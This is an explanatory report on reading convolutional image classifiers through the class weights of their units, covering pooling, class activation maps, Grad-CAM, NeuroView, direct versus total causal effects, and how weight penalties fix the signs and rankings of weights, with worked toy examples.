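# Reading convolutional networks through per-class weights on their units, and how training data changes what is read

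## What is a convolutional unit, and how does a linear classifier use it?

A convolutional neural network is a computer program that can sort images into classes. It takes in an image as a grid of numbers and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "bedroom", "kitchen" and "beach". A training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers over many labelled images until the scores mostly agree with the labels. Many of these networks end in a linear layer, which computes each class's score as a weighted sum of measurements of the image, often a thousand or more. Each measurement comes from one filter inside the network, so each filter has a weight for every class. The weight is positive if a strong response from the filter raises the class's score and negative if it lowers it. To find out what counts for or against "bedroom", one can read the weights for that class.

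Convolutional networks dominated computer vision from about 2012, the year the AlexNet network appeared, to 2020, according to Li, Adeli and colleagues (2025) in *Image Classification with CNNs*. Transformers, a design that came from work on language, have taken over since 2021. Most experiments on class weights date from the convolutional period and used AlexNet or its deeper successors VGG, GoogLeNet and ResNet.

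### Filters, activation maps and units

A colour image 32 pixels wide and 32 pixels high is a block of 32 × 32 × 3 numbers, with one sheet each for red, green and blue. A filter is a much smaller block of numbers, say 5 × 5 × 3. In Li and colleagues' example, the network lays the filter over a 5 × 5 patch of the image, multiplies each of the filter's 75 numbers by the image number beneath it, and adds up the products and one further number, the filter's bias, to get a single number for that patch. The filter then slides across the image one pixel at a time, and the network repeats the calculation with the same 75 numbers at each position. The filter fits at 28 positions across the image (32 − 5 + 1) and 28 down, so the results form a 28 × 28 grid, called the activation map. Its values are high where the patch matches the pattern in the filter and low elsewhere. Because the filter's numbers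 stay the same, a pattern gets the same response in the left half of the image as in the right.

A layer of the network has many filters. Six filters produce six activation maps, which stack into a 28 × 28 × 6 block that the next layer processes like an image. Each filter in that next layer measures 5 × 5 × 6, so it combines all six maps. Ten such filters produce ten maps of 24 × 24. Each value in these maps depends on a 9 × 9 patch of the original picture, compared with 5 × 5 in the first layer, and the patch keeps growing with depth. This is part of why filters at different depths respond to different things. First-layer filters often respond to edges at a particular angle or pairs of opposing colours, while deeper ones tend to respond to larger structures such as eyes or letters.

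Convolutional networks apply an operation called ReLU (rectified linear unit) between layers. TU Delft (2022) defines it in its course notes as max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) gives an example with three weighted sums, in which the first, 0.67, stays the same and the third, about −3.02, becomes 0. Without a nonlinear operation such as ReLU between them, stacked convolutional layers would reduce to one linear operation, and adding layers would gain nothing. ReLU also makes class weights easier to read, because an activation map after ReLU contains no negative values.

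In this report, a *unit* is one filter of a convolutional layer, and it produces one activation map per image. Feucht and Bau note that some researchers use "neuron" for a whole filter together with its map, while others call the map a "channel" and use "neuron" for a single position in it.

### Pooling

An activation map records where a unit responds, but a classifier has to give one answer for the whole picture, so it needs a single number per unit. Pooling produces this number by taking the average or maximum of the map. The textbook section Dive into Deep Learning's *Pooling* explains that the operation handles each map separately and has no trainable parameters. Networks also use local pooling, which shrinks a map by summarising small windows of it, but class weights apply to values pooled over the entire map.

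Suppose a unit's map has only four positions, with the values 6, 2, 0 and 0. Its average is 2 and its maximum is 6. A map with a weak response of 2 at every position has the same average, but its maximum is only 2. The average therefore can't distinguish a strong response to a small part of the picture from a weak response to all of it, while the maximum keeps only the peak value.

The choice also affects what the units learn. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, trained GoogLeNet both ways on photographs of objects. The two versions classified about equally well, with the top prediction wrong on 35.0% of images under average pooling and 35.6% under maximum pooling. When the network had to locate the object as well as name it, the error was 56.4% with average pooling and 57.8% with maximum pooling. This modest gap fits their explanation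 that average pooling encourages a response across the whole object, while under maximum pooling a response to one distinctive part is enough.

Zhou and colleagues describe their pooling as an average but write it as a sum over positions. On the 13 × 13 grid of their modified AlexNet, the sum is 169 times the average, so a classifier that uses the sum gives the same scores with weights 169 times smaller. The raw size of a weight therefore means little unless one knows how the network pools.

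### From pooled values to probabilities

Write $F_k$ for the pooled value of unit $k$. The linear classifier computes the score of class $c$ as

$$S_c = b_c + \sum_k w_{ck} F_k$$

where $w_{ck}$ is the *class weight* of unit $k$ for class $c$, and $b_c$ is the bias of the class, the score it would have if every pooled value were zero. Zhou and colleagues set all the biases to zero and report little or no effect on accuracy. Put together, the class weights form a weight matrix with one row per class and one column per unit. It can be large. Their modified AlexNet has 1,024 units in its last convolutional layer and 1,000 classes, hence 1,024,000 class weights.

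The scores $S_c$ are called *logits*. A logit can be any number, including a negative one, so a final step called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Softmax raises $e$ to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of these results, which gives positive numbers that sum to 1.

This example uses three units, called "bed", "sky" and "stove", and assumes for now that the names fit what the units respond to. The image shows a one-room flat with a bed and a stove. The pooled values are 2 for "bed", 0 for "sky" and 1 for "stove", and there are no biases.

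| Class | Weight of "bed" | Weight of "sky" | Weight of "stove" | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedroom | 1.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 2.5 | 0.88 |
| Kitchen | −0.5 | −1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.12 |
| Beach | −1 | 2 | −1 | −3 | 0.004 |

For "bedroom" the sum is 1.5 × 2 + (−1) × 0 + (−0.5) × 1 = 2.5. The exponentials of the three logits are about 12.18, 1.65 and 0.05, and dividing each by their total of 13.88 gives the last column. The largest weight in the table, the 2 that links "sky" to "beach", adds nothing to the "beach" logit because the pooled value for "sky" is zero. The *contribution* of a unit is its class weight times its pooled value, measured from a stated baseline. With zero as the baseline, "bed" contributes +3 to the "bedroom" logit, "stove" contributes −0.5 and "sky" contributes nothing.

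Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities. Adding 10 to all three logits would multiply every exponential by the same factor, which would cancel. Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression* derives that the difference between two logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Bedroom's logit is 2 higher than kitchen's, so bedroom is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as probable. The word "logit" comes from these log-odds.

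The same textbook section gives the rule by which training changes the weights, which explains much about how they get their signs. For each image, the rule takes the predicted probability of a class and subtracts 1 if the class is correct and 0 if it is not. It multiplies this difference by each unit's pooled value and by the step size, then subtracts the result from the unit's weight for that class. A class weight is the result of very many such steps. If the flat is labelled "bedroom" and the step size is 0.1, the bedroom weight of "bed" rises from 1.5 to about 1.52, and its kitchen weight falls from −0.5 to about −0.52 because "kitchen" was wrongly given a probability of 12%. The beach weight of "bed" hardly changes. All three weights of "sky" stay the same because the unit's pooled value was zero. The bedroom weight of "stove" also rises slightly, from −0.5 to about −0.49, only because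 a stove was in a picture labelled "bedroom".

### A list for the class, a heat map for the image

Another way to explain an image classifier is a heat map, which colours the parts of a photograph that raised the score. In a network of this type, the class weights can produce one through a technique called class activation mapping. In the toy example, the map of the "bed" unit has the values 6, 2, 0 and 0. If the map of the "stove" unit has the values 0, 0, 0 and 4, the two averages are 2 and 1, as before. Multiplying each map by its bedroom weight and adding the results position by position gives 9, 3, 0 and −2, which average 2.5, the bedroom logit. The kitchen weights give −3, −1, 0 and 6, which average 0.5, the kitchen logit. A heat map of this kind shows how much each position in one image contributes to the logit of one class, so it changes with the class. In a photograph of a domed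 building, Zhou and colleagues found that the map for "dome" highlighted the round upper part and the map for "palace" highlighted the flat part below.

Suppose a different photograph shows a bedroom with a wide window and no stove, and its pooled values are 2 for "bed", 1 for "sky" and 0 for "stove". The logits become 2 for bedroom, −2 for kitchen and 0 for beach, and every heat map changes, but the nine weights in the table stay the same. Because the weights belong to the classes and apply to any image, we can use them to answer questions that no single heat map can settle, such as what counts against a beach. In *NeuroView*, which connects the units of every layer to the linear classifier, Barberan, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2021) object that heat-map methods work image by image and reveal little about the class. In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong,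 Santurkar and Mądry (2021) cite evidence that explanations of single examples can mislead people about how a model decides overall.

The weights don't show where in a picture a unit responded or which units were active in that picture. Explaining why a particular picture of a flat was classified as a bedroom also requires the pooled values.

### The image collections

Training changes a weight only to the extent that this helps separate the listed classes, so the weights depend as much on the collection of images as on the network. If "bedroom" and "beach" were the only classes, training would not give the "stove" unit a strong weight for kitchens.

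ImageNet is a collection of photographs labelled with the names of objects. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the yearly contest, begun in 2010, that made it the common benchmark. The commonly used version has more than 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes, such as "sea snake", "sandwich", "vase" and "leopard", according to *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Computer-Aided Detection* (2016).

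Places205 and Places365 label the scene instead. Places205 has 2.5 million images in 205 scene classes, and the standard version of Places365 has 1,803,460 training images in 365 classes (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2016, *Places*). For example, "elevator" names an object in ImageNet, but Places splits it by whether the observer stands at the elevator door, inside the elevator, or in the lobby.

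Texture collections contain pictures of surfaces, classed by material or pattern, and the pictures may show no object. Barberan and colleagues use a collection that Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2020) made by merging three public sets in *A Compact Convolutional Neural Network for Surface Defect Inspection*. It has 8,674 images in 64 classes, including wood, blanket, cloth and leather.

Two smaller sets have nearly the same name. "Places10" is a sample of ten Places365 classes that Barberan and colleagues drew to save training time, including ballroom, barn, aquarium, baseball field and badlands. Wong and colleagues' "Places-10" consists of airport terminal, boat deck, bridge, butcher's shop, outdoor church, hotel room, laundromat, river, ski slope and volcano. The five Places10 classes named here are not in Places-10, so the sets share at most five classes. An ordinary ResNet-50 reached 92.7%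 accuracy on Places10 and 83.3% on Places-10, but because the classes differ, the gap is not evidence that one group trained a better network.

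## How does each unit get a weight for each class?

In the toy example of bedrooms, kitchens and beaches, the pooled values went straight into a linear layer. The original AlexNet and VGG instead have a stack of fully connected layers after the last convolution. Each output of a fully connected layer is a weighted sum of all its inputs, and a ReLU follows every layer except the final one, so no single weight in the stack links the "bed" unit to "bedroom".

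Researchers have avoided this problem in two ways. They can use a network in which pooling and one linear layer follow the last convolution, so that each unit in the last convolutional layer has a weight for each class. Or they can connect every convolutional layer to the classifier, so that every unit in the network has class weights.

### Why fully connected layers get in the way

Suppose the "bed" unit is in the last convolutional layer of VGG. The network puts the values from every position of every map into one long list, rather than reducing each map to one number. Each entry has its own weight for each of several thousand intermediate values, so a response on the left of the picture may raise an intermediate value that the same response on the right would lower. ReLU then sets some of the intermediate values to zero, and which ones depends on the rest of the picture. The "bed" unit's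 effect on the "bedroom" score therefore depends on where the bed is and what else is in the picture.

Lin, Chen and Yan (2013), in *Network In Network*, objected that these layers act as a black box between the classes and the convolutional layers. They proposed giving the last convolutional layer exactly one map per class, averaging each map and feeding the averages to softmax. For CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, that means ten maps. Such a network has no learned class weights. Its weight matrix is in effect the identity, with a 1 for each map's own class and a 0 for every other. *Do We Need Fully Connected Output Layers in Convolutional Networks?* (2020) describes the design this way. The last step is then very easy to interpret, but finding out what counts for "bedroom" now requires examining what feeds the bedroom map.

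Zhou and colleagues kept the averaging and put a trainable linear layer after it, which frees the number of units from the number of classes. They cut AlexNet and VGG off after the fifth group of convolutions and GoogLeNet somewhat before its end. To each they added a convolutional layer of 1,024 filters, average pooling over the whole map, and one linear layer with softmax. Then they fine-tuned the result on ImageNet, meaning that they continued training from the existing numbers instead of starting afresh. (Starting afresh gave similar results.)

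The operation costs some accuracy. The table gives the top-1 error, the share of ImageNet validation images for which the highest-scoring class is wrong.

| Network | Original | With pooling and one linear layer |
|---|---|---|
| VGG | 31.2% | 33.4% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.9% | 35.0% |
| AlexNet | 42.6% | 51.1% |
| AlexNet, with two convolutional layers added | 42.6% | 44.9% |

Zhou and colleagues sum this up as a drop of 1–2% in most cases. That fits the top-5 error, which counts a mistake only if the right class is missing from the five highest scores. For VGG, it rises from 11.4% to 12.2%. Top-1 error rises more, typically by about two to three points, and by 8.5 points for the plain AlexNet. The increase for VGG also depends on the baseline used. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, put the top-1 error of the off-the-shelf VGG-16 at 30.4%, which makes the increase about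 three points.

Networks can be accurate without fully connected layers. Lin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had a test error of 10.4% with average pooling. With a fully connected layer instead, the error was 11.6%, or 10.9% with dropout, which randomly sets half the inputs to zero during training to prevent overfitting. On ImageNet, Zhou and colleagues list the *Network In Network* design at 41.9% error, slightly lower than AlexNet. The loss of accuracy in the table seems to come from removing fully connected layers from networks designed around them. Three of AlexNet's eight trained layers are fully connected, so removing them takes away much of its depth, and adding two convolutional layers recovers most of the lost accuracy.

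Later networks provide class weights without being modified. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced ResNet, which ends in average pooling over the whole map and a single linear layer for the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Its 50-layer version has 2,048 pooled values, so anyone who downloads the network can read 2,048,000 class weights without retraining. The original GoogLeNet also ended in average pooling. Zhou and colleagues shortened it because its last maps are only 7 × 7 and they wanted heat maps on a 14 × 14 grid. This change added three points of error and was not needed to obtain the class weights.

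ResNet slightly complicates the idea of a unit. Its layers come in blocks, and each block adds its output to its input, map by map, before its final ReLU. Map 500 at the end of the network is therefore the sum of filter 500's output in the last block and what earlier blocks put into map 500. The class weight applies to this sum, so strictly speaking it belongs to several filters.

### Exchanging the sums

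Once a network has this form, the step from class weights to a heat map takes one line of algebra. Write $f_k(x,y)$ for the value of unit $k$'s activation map at position $(x,y)$ and $Z$ for the number of positions, and leave out the bias. The pooled value is the average of the map, so the logit of class $c$ is

$$S_c = \sum_k w_{ck}\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{x,y} f_k(x,y)$$

This expression first adds up over positions, separately for each unit, and then over units. The weight $w_{ck}$ is the same at every position, so it can move inside the inner sum, and a finite double sum comes to the same total in either order. Adding over the units first gives

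$$S_c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{x,y} M_c(x,y), \qquad M_c(x,y) = \sum_k w_{ck}\, f_k(x,y)$$

$M_c$ is the class activation map, which assigns one number to each position. These numbers average exactly to the logit, as 9, 3, 0 and −2 averaged to 2.5 in the toy bedroom. Zhou and colleagues then stretch the small grid to the size of the photograph.

This design is close to the one-map-per-class arrangement. A filter one position wide, with the class weights of $c$ as its numbers, would output $M_c$, and averaging that output gives the logit. Lin and colleagues have such filters at the end of their network, followed by a ReLU. Without that ReLU, weighting and then averaging would give the same result as averaging and then weighting.

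The exchange works only if the classifier is linear and the pooling is a sum or an average. It fails with maximum pooling. The maxima of the two active toy maps are 6 for "bed" and 4 for "stove", so the bedroom logit would be 1.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 4 = 7, whereas the four numbers of $M_c$ average 2.5 and add up to 10. The class weights of a network with maximum pooling are still as easy to read as any others, but the heat map no longer adds up to the score.

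Grad-CAM, a method by Selvaraju and colleagues, gets such weights from networks that still have their fully connected layers. It computes the gradient of the logit with respect to each value in a unit's map, then averages these gradients over the map. Each gradient measures how fast the logit would change if that value changed slightly. In a network with average pooling and one linear layer, the gradient at every position is $w_{ck}/Z$, so the method returns the class weights up to a constant factor. Grad-CAM doesn't require changing or retraining the network, so VGG-16 keeps its 30.4% error.

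In VGG-16, the gradient depends on which ReLUs in the fully connected layers are active, and this changes from image to image, so Grad-CAM gives each unit a separate weight for each class in each image. Averaging these weights over many photographs of bedrooms would hide the difference between a unit that raised the bedroom score in half of them and lowered it in the other half, and a unit that never affected the score, because both averages would be near zero.

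### Class-specific units

Each unit has a weight for each class, so one can rank the units by their weights for a given class. Zhou and colleagues call the top-ranked units class-specific units. They ranked the units in two versions of the AlexNet with two extra convolutional layers, one trained on ImageNet and the other on Places. To see what a unit responds to, they collected the images that gave it the strongest responses and cut out the part of each image that caused the response.

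Highly ranked units for the ImageNet class "Lakeland terrier" respond to dog faces and body fur. Those for "living room" in Places respond to sofas, tables and fireplaces, and those for "classroom" respond to blackboards, chairs and tables. Zhou and colleagues infer that the network learns a "bag of words", with the units as words and the picture as the document. The phrase comes from text classification, where a simple program counts the words in a document and ignores their order.

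Half of that inference follows from average pooling, which discards positions. A linear classifier on pooled values can't use the arrangement of sofa and table unless some single unit already responds to it. The pictures add suggestive but thin evidence that the "words" are things a person can recognise. They show the top three units for three chosen classes in each network, and the reader judges by eye what the images have in common. They omit the other end of the ranking, where the units that count against a living room would be. The exercise also didn't test whether the network still recognised living rooms with the fireplace unit switched off.

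### New classes for the same units

The units of a trained network can also get weights for classes it wasn't trained on. Zhou and colleagues kept their ImageNet-trained GoogLeNet unchanged, computed the pooled values for images from another collection, and trained a linear support vector machine (SVM) on those values. Like the linear classifier in the toy example, a linear SVM has one signed weight per unit per class, but its training picks the weights that leave the widest possible gap between the examples of a class and the other images. Its scores aren't log-odds, so their exponentials don't give probabilities.

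The units also worked well on other datasets. On SUN397, a collection with 397 scene classes, the SVM reached 51.3% accuracy, against 42.6% for an SVM on the output of a fully connected layer of AlexNet. On Caltech256, a collection of object photographs, it reached 78.1%, against 67.2% for the AlexNet features. An SVM on the pooled values of the unmodified GoogLeNet scored slightly higher on both, at 51.7% and 79.0%, so shortening the network made its units only slightly less useful for classification.

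The SVM's weights also produce heat maps, by the same exchange of sums. In a collection of human actions, the map for "cleaning the floor" highlighted the mop. Zhou and colleagues also took ten SUN scene classes, with 4,675 images in which people had labelled every object, and trained an SVM to separate each class from the other nine. The objects that overlapped most often with the highlighted regions were frequently typical of the scene. They then trained a detector for written text, using 350 street photographs containing text as positive examples and random outdoor scenes as negative ones. Its heat maps highlighted the lettering, although the network had been trained without any labels for text. These last two experiments had no separate test images, so they show what the weights pick out but don't measure how well the classifiers would do on new images.

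Using the same network for every collection makes the weights easier to compare. Unit 37 is always the same filter, so its weights for a SUN bedroom and a Caltech object refer to the same measurement. This would not hold if a new network were trained on each collection, because unit 37 would be a different filter each time.

### NeuroView connects every layer

The class weights described so far apply only to the last convolutional layer. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (Shah, Ilyas and Mądry, 2024) counts 22,720 filters in ResNet-50. Only the 2,048 filters in the last layer have class weights, so about nine tenths of the filters have none. If the edges and colours detected in early layers count for or against a class, we can see this in the last layer only after later filters have combined them into other features.

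NeuroView, a family of networks that Barberan and colleagues designed in 2021, gives every convolutional unit its own weight for each class. VGG11, for example, has eight convolutional layers with 64, 128, 256, 256, 512, 512, 512 and 512 filters, for a total of 2,752 units.

NeuroView first turns each unit's response into a code between 0 and 1, based on theory from *From Hard to Soft* (Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2018). At each position, a filter computes a weighted sum, $s$, which then goes through ReLU. The output of ReLU is $s$ times a label, which is 1 for "on" and 0 for "off". Choosing between on and off is a form of vector quantization (VQ), which replaces a measurement with the label of the region it falls into.

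Such a hard label carries no information about confidence, since a weighted sum of 0.01 and one of 6 both get a 1. Balestriero and Baraniuk replace it by the probability that the input belongs to the "on" region, under a statistical model in which each region corresponds to a bell-shaped cluster of inputs. For ReLU this probability is the sigmoid function,

$$q = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}} = \frac{e^{s}}{e^{s}+1}$$

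The right-hand form is softmax with two options, "on" with a logit of $s$ and "off" with a logit of 0. A weighted sum of 0 gives 0.5, a sum of 2 gives 0.88, a sum of 6 gives 0.998 and a sum of −3 gives 0.05. The soft code also lets the classifier's errors reach the filters, because the sigmoid has a nonzero slope everywhere. A hard label would block them, since it is flat on either side of its jump and its gradient there is zero.

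Next, NeuroView pools the codes of each unit over the image by taking their average or their maximum. If the weighted sums of the "bed" unit at its four positions are 6, 2, −3 and −3, its activation map after ReLU is 6, 2, 0, 0. The codes are 0.998, 0.881, 0.047 and 0.047, with an average of 0.49 and a maximum of 0.998. The average is roughly the share of the image in which the unit is on, and the maximum roughly indicates whether it is on anywhere. Beyond a certain point, a stronger response hardly changes either value. If all four sums doubled, the average after ReLU would double from 2 to 4, but the average code would only rise from 0.49 to 0.50.

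NeuroView then joins the pooled codes of all layers into one list, which has 2,752 numbers for VGG11, and feeds it to a single linear classifier. For ten classes, this classifier has 27,520 class weights. The logit is the same weighted sum as before, except that the pooled code $z_j$ of unit $j$ replaces $F_k$, and $j$ runs over the units of all layers.

Because every $z_j$ lies between 0 and 1, a unit can raise or lower a logit by at most the size of its weight. This puts first-layer and last-layer units on a common scale, which raw activations would not.

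Finally, Barberan and colleagues train the filters and the classifier together, starting from random numbers and using the same labels. Each convolutional layer still feeds the next, as in VGG11, but also connects directly to the classifier.

NeuroView improved accuracy on Places10, the ten-class sample of Places365, although making a network easier to read usually lowers it. Built on VGG11, NeuroView reached 94.0%, against 92.9% for the standard VGG11. It also did better than the standard ResNet-50. With AlexNet the gain was far larger, from 79.6% to 89.6%, which cuts errors roughly in half. Telling ten scene classes apart is an easy task, though, and ImageNet's 1,000 classes might be harder for a single linear layer. Barberan and colleagues also used the weights to count the concepts behind each class, test the role of colour and compare collections of images.

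### The direct effect and the total effect

Barberan and colleagues write that their architecture establishes a "direct, causal link" between each unit's state and the classification. Whether they are right depends on how a unit's effect is defined.

Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, gives the standard form of the distinction between total and direct effects. The total effect of one variable on another is how much the second changes when we set the first to a new value and let everything downstream respond. The direct effect is how much it changes when we hold all the variables in between fixed. Pearl's classic example is a birth-control pill suspected of causing thrombosis. Pregnancy also raises the risk of thrombosis, and the pill prevents pregnancies. So the pill might raise the risk directly while lowering it indirectly, and its total effect could be to raise or lower the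 risk.

In NeuroView an early unit is in the position of the pill. If someone changes filter $j$ so that its pooled code changes by $\Delta z_j$, the logit changes by

$$\Delta S_c = w_{cj}\,\Delta z_j + \sum_{k} w_{ck}\,\Delta z_k$$

where $k$ runs over the units in later layers. The first term is the direct effect and the sum is the indirect effect. The class weight $w_{cj}$ appears only in the first term.

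A unit's weight for a class and its total effect on that class's logit can have opposite signs. Suppose an early unit responds to long horizontal edges and has a weight of −0.4 for "bedroom". A "bed" unit in the last layer relies on those edges and has a weight of 1.5. Lowering the edge unit's code by 0.5 directly changes the bedroom logit by (−0.4) × (−0.5) = +0.2. If this also lowers the "bed" unit's code by 0.4, the logit changes by a further 1.5 × (−0.4) = −0.6. The total change is −0.4, so weakening the edge unit lowers the bedroom logit even though the unit's weight for "bedroom" is negative.

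The claim of a direct causal link is therefore correct in Pearl's sense of "direct", but misleading if it is taken to cover everything the unit does. The direct effect is still useful. In a linear system, as Pearl notes, it equals the coefficient on the path and doesn't depend on the values of the other variables. The last step of NeuroView is linear, so $w_{cj}$ is the same for every picture. The indirect effect runs through sigmoids and ReLUs and varies from one picture to the next, so no fixed number per class could express the total effect. The class weight also has a practical use, because if an engineer deletes the connection from unit $j$ to class $c$ in the classifier and leaves the filter alone, the logit changes by exactly $-w_{cj} z_j$.

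If a filter in NeuroView is deleted by setting its numbers and bias to zero, its unit still contributes half its weight to every logit, because the filter's weighted sum is then zero and the sigmoid of zero is 0.5.

For units in the last convolutional layer, the direct effect on the logit is the total effect, because there are no later units and the sum in the formula is empty. This holds for Zhou and colleagues' networks and for the last layer of NeuroView. But in VGG11 the last layer has 512 of the 2,752 units. For the other 2,240, which NeuroView was designed to add, the class weight can differ from the total effect.

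Shah and colleagues estimate total effects with a method called COAR. They set all the parameters in a random 5% of ResNet-50's filters to zero, record the correct class's logit minus the highest wrong-class logit for a given image, and repeat this with 100,000 random selections. They then use linear regression to give each filter a signed score, so that the sum of the remaining filters' scores predicts this difference as well as possible. The predictions correlated strongly with the results of ablations that were not used to fit the regression.

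A COAR score resembles a class weight in that both are signed numbers that can be added up. But a COAR score includes influence through later layers, applies to one image at a time, and takes a great deal of computing, while a class weight takes none. Shah and colleagues also warn that zeroing a filter doesn't remove it from the network. Zeroing gives the later layers kinds of values that did not occur in training, and the scores measure the response to those values.

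*Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024) reports that neurons in CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with captions, have a negligible direct effect on the output. The versions of CLIP studied were built on transformers rather than convolutional networks. Their neurons affect the output through attention heads in later layers, which pass information between parts of the image.

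Total effects also proved hard to interpret. When Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the outputs of all the neurons in one layer with their averages, classification accuracy on ImageNet was 52.3%. When they averaged out only the part that flows from those neurons through later attention heads to the output, accuracy was 29.6%. They attribute the greater damage from the smaller intervention to self-repair, in which later parts of the network partly compensate when a neuron's output changes. A list of direct weights for CLIP's neurons would have been nearly useless. NeuroView is a less extreme case, because its training connects every unit directly to the classifier and encourages the network to use those connections. Its direct effects are unlikely to be negligible, but CLIP shows that they can't be substituted for total effects.

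### Whose weights are they?

A second difficulty with NeuroView is that its units and weights belong to a different network from the original AlexNet, though the two share a convolutional layout. If the wide classifier only showed how AlexNet works, accuracy should have stayed about the same, but it rose by ten percentage points.

NeuroView changes two things at once, and either could explain the jump. It drops the fully connected layers, which Lin and colleagues had found prone to overfitting, a greater risk with a small collection like Places10. It also changes how the early layers are trained. In a standard network, the classifier's errors reach the first layer only after passing back through all the others. In NeuroView they also arrive directly, so training adjusts a first-layer filter both for how later filters use its output and for how the classifier uses it directly. He and colleagues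 mention earlier networks that used a milder form of this, with auxiliary classifiers attached to a few intermediate layers to keep the training signal from fading. The direct connections that make NeuroView's early units readable therefore also partly shape what those units learn. A strong weight on a colour unit in NeuroView's first layer is only a reason to suspect that colour matters in the standard AlexNet.

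One can keep the original units by freezing the network and training only the wide classifier. In *Head2Toe*, Evci, Dumoulin and colleagues (2022) did this with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They wanted to adapt it efficiently to new tasks and weren't especially interested in reading the weights, but the construction is much the same. They averaged each map over patches, so each unit had several values and got a weight for each. They rescaled each layer's values to a common overall size, which worked better than rescaling each value separately or not rescaling. An image could yield 1.7 million values, too many to fit with the 1,000 training images available for each task. So they trained one classifier, ranked the values by the size of their weights across all classes, and trained a second classifier on only the highest-ranked values.

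Average accuracy over 19 tasks was 65.8%, compared with 57.0% for a linear classifier on the last layer alone and 63.6% for fine-tuning the whole network. The gain varied widely by task. Accuracy rose from 47.5% to 84.1% on photographs of house numbers, barely changed on cat and dog breeds (87.4% to 87.6%), and fell from 34.4% to 32.9% on the scenes of SUN397. ImageNet already contains many dog breeds, so the last layer has the information needed to distinguish them. Digits are not part of ImageNet, and the later layers had evidently discarded information about them that the earlier layers still held.

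Part of the benefit of early units may come from having more units to choose from, which helps even when the extra units come from a last layer. In a preliminary experiment, Evci and colleagues added only the intermediate layer with the best test results for each task, and accuracy improved by 3.5% on average. Adding the last layer of a second ImageNet network instead came within 1% of that.

Freezing the network preserves its original units, but the newly trained classifier makes the decision. This classifier may put a large weight on an early unit whose information ResNet-50 discards before its own last layer, where it classifies the image. The new weights are therefore good evidence of what the units contain, but only the weights the network itself uses are evidence of how it decides. A standard ResNet has such per-class weights only in its last layer.

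A linear classifier can miss some of the information in early layers. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) mostly uses linear classifiers on intermediate layers, but for comparison it also inserts an extra layer of 512 values with a ReLU before the final sum. This improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, most of all in the third layer from the end, because some of the information was in combinations of units that a weighted sum can't express. An early unit with a weight near zero may still matter a good deal to the class if the class depends on whether that unit responds together with another. The later convolutional layers detect such combinations.

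## What do the sign and size of a weight mean?

In the toy example, the "bed" unit has a weight of 1.5 for "bedroom" and −0.5 for "kitchen". By definition, these weights set how much the unit raises or lowers each class's logit. They don't establish that a bed counts strongly for a bedroom and weakly against a kitchen, because two classifiers can give every image the same probabilities and still differ in the signs and ranking of their weights. A unit can also have a large weight for a class to which it has no statistical relation. Barberan and colleagues read NeuroView's weights as this kind of evidence, taking the size of a weight as the amount by which the unit amplifies or lessens the prediction of a class.

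### Adding the same amount for every class

If we add 1 to all three weights of the "bed" unit, every logit for the picture of the one-room flat rises by 2, because the unit's pooled value there is 2.

| Class | Weight of "bed" | After adding 1 | Logit | New logit | Probability, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedroom | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 0.88 |
| Kitchen | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.12 |
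| Beach | −1 | 0 | −3 | −1 | 0.004 |

The kitchen weight is now positive, but no probability has changed. Simon, Friedman and Hastie (2013) give the general case in *A Blockwise Descent Algorithm for Group-penalized Multiresponse and Multinomial Regression*. Adding any amount $\delta$ to unit $k$'s weight for every class changes every logit by the same amount, $\delta F_k$, which cancels in the softmax.

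This is a problem when ranking the units for one class. Adding 3 to the "stove" unit's weight for every class would raise its bedroom weight from −0.5 to 2.5 and rank it above "bed" for bedrooms. *Nuclear penalized multinomial regression with an application to predicting at bat outcomes* (2017), an analysis of baseball results, raises the same worry about comparing different variables' coefficients for one outcome.

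Training usually includes a penalty on large weights, and this removes the ambiguity. If the penalty is the sum of the squared weights, with the same strength for every class, a shift of $\delta$ changes unit $k$'s share of it to

$$\sum_c (w_{ck}+\delta)^2 = \sum_c w_{ck}^2 + 2\delta\sum_c w_{ck} + C\delta^2$$

where $C$ is the number of classes. The predictions don't depend on $\delta$, so the best solution is simply the one with the smallest penalty. The expression is smallest when $\delta$ is minus the average of the unit's weights, which makes the shifted weights sum to zero. The weights in the toy example already do so. For "bed" the squares add up to 3.5, and adding 1 to each weight raises the total to 6.5.

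A different penalty selects a different version. *Regularization Paths for Generalized Linear Models via Coordinate Descent* (Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani, 2010) proves that a penalty on absolute values centres each unit's weights on their median instead of their mean. The median for "bed" is −0.5, and subtracting it gives weights of 2, 0 and −0.5, whose absolute values add up to 2.5 instead of 3. Kitchen's weight is now zero, but the probabilities in the table stay the same. A zero in a sparse classifier therefore doesn't mean the unit has no bearing on the class.

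Without a penalty, the sum of a unit's weights over the classes stays at its random starting value. Training changes the individual weights, but the changes add up to zero because the predicted probabilities sum to 1 and exactly one class is correct. *Neural Mechanics* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2020) shows that weight decay, a penalty that shrinks all weights slightly at each step, makes the sum fall exponentially towards zero. In the last layer of a VGG-16 trained for 100 passes through Tiny ImageNet, the measured sums matched the formula almost perfectly. The fall can be slow: with a step size of 0.1 and a decay of 0.0001, about two thirds of the original sum remains after 40,000 steps. This hardly matters in a network with 1,000 classes, because small random starting weights of both signs average out to nearly zero.

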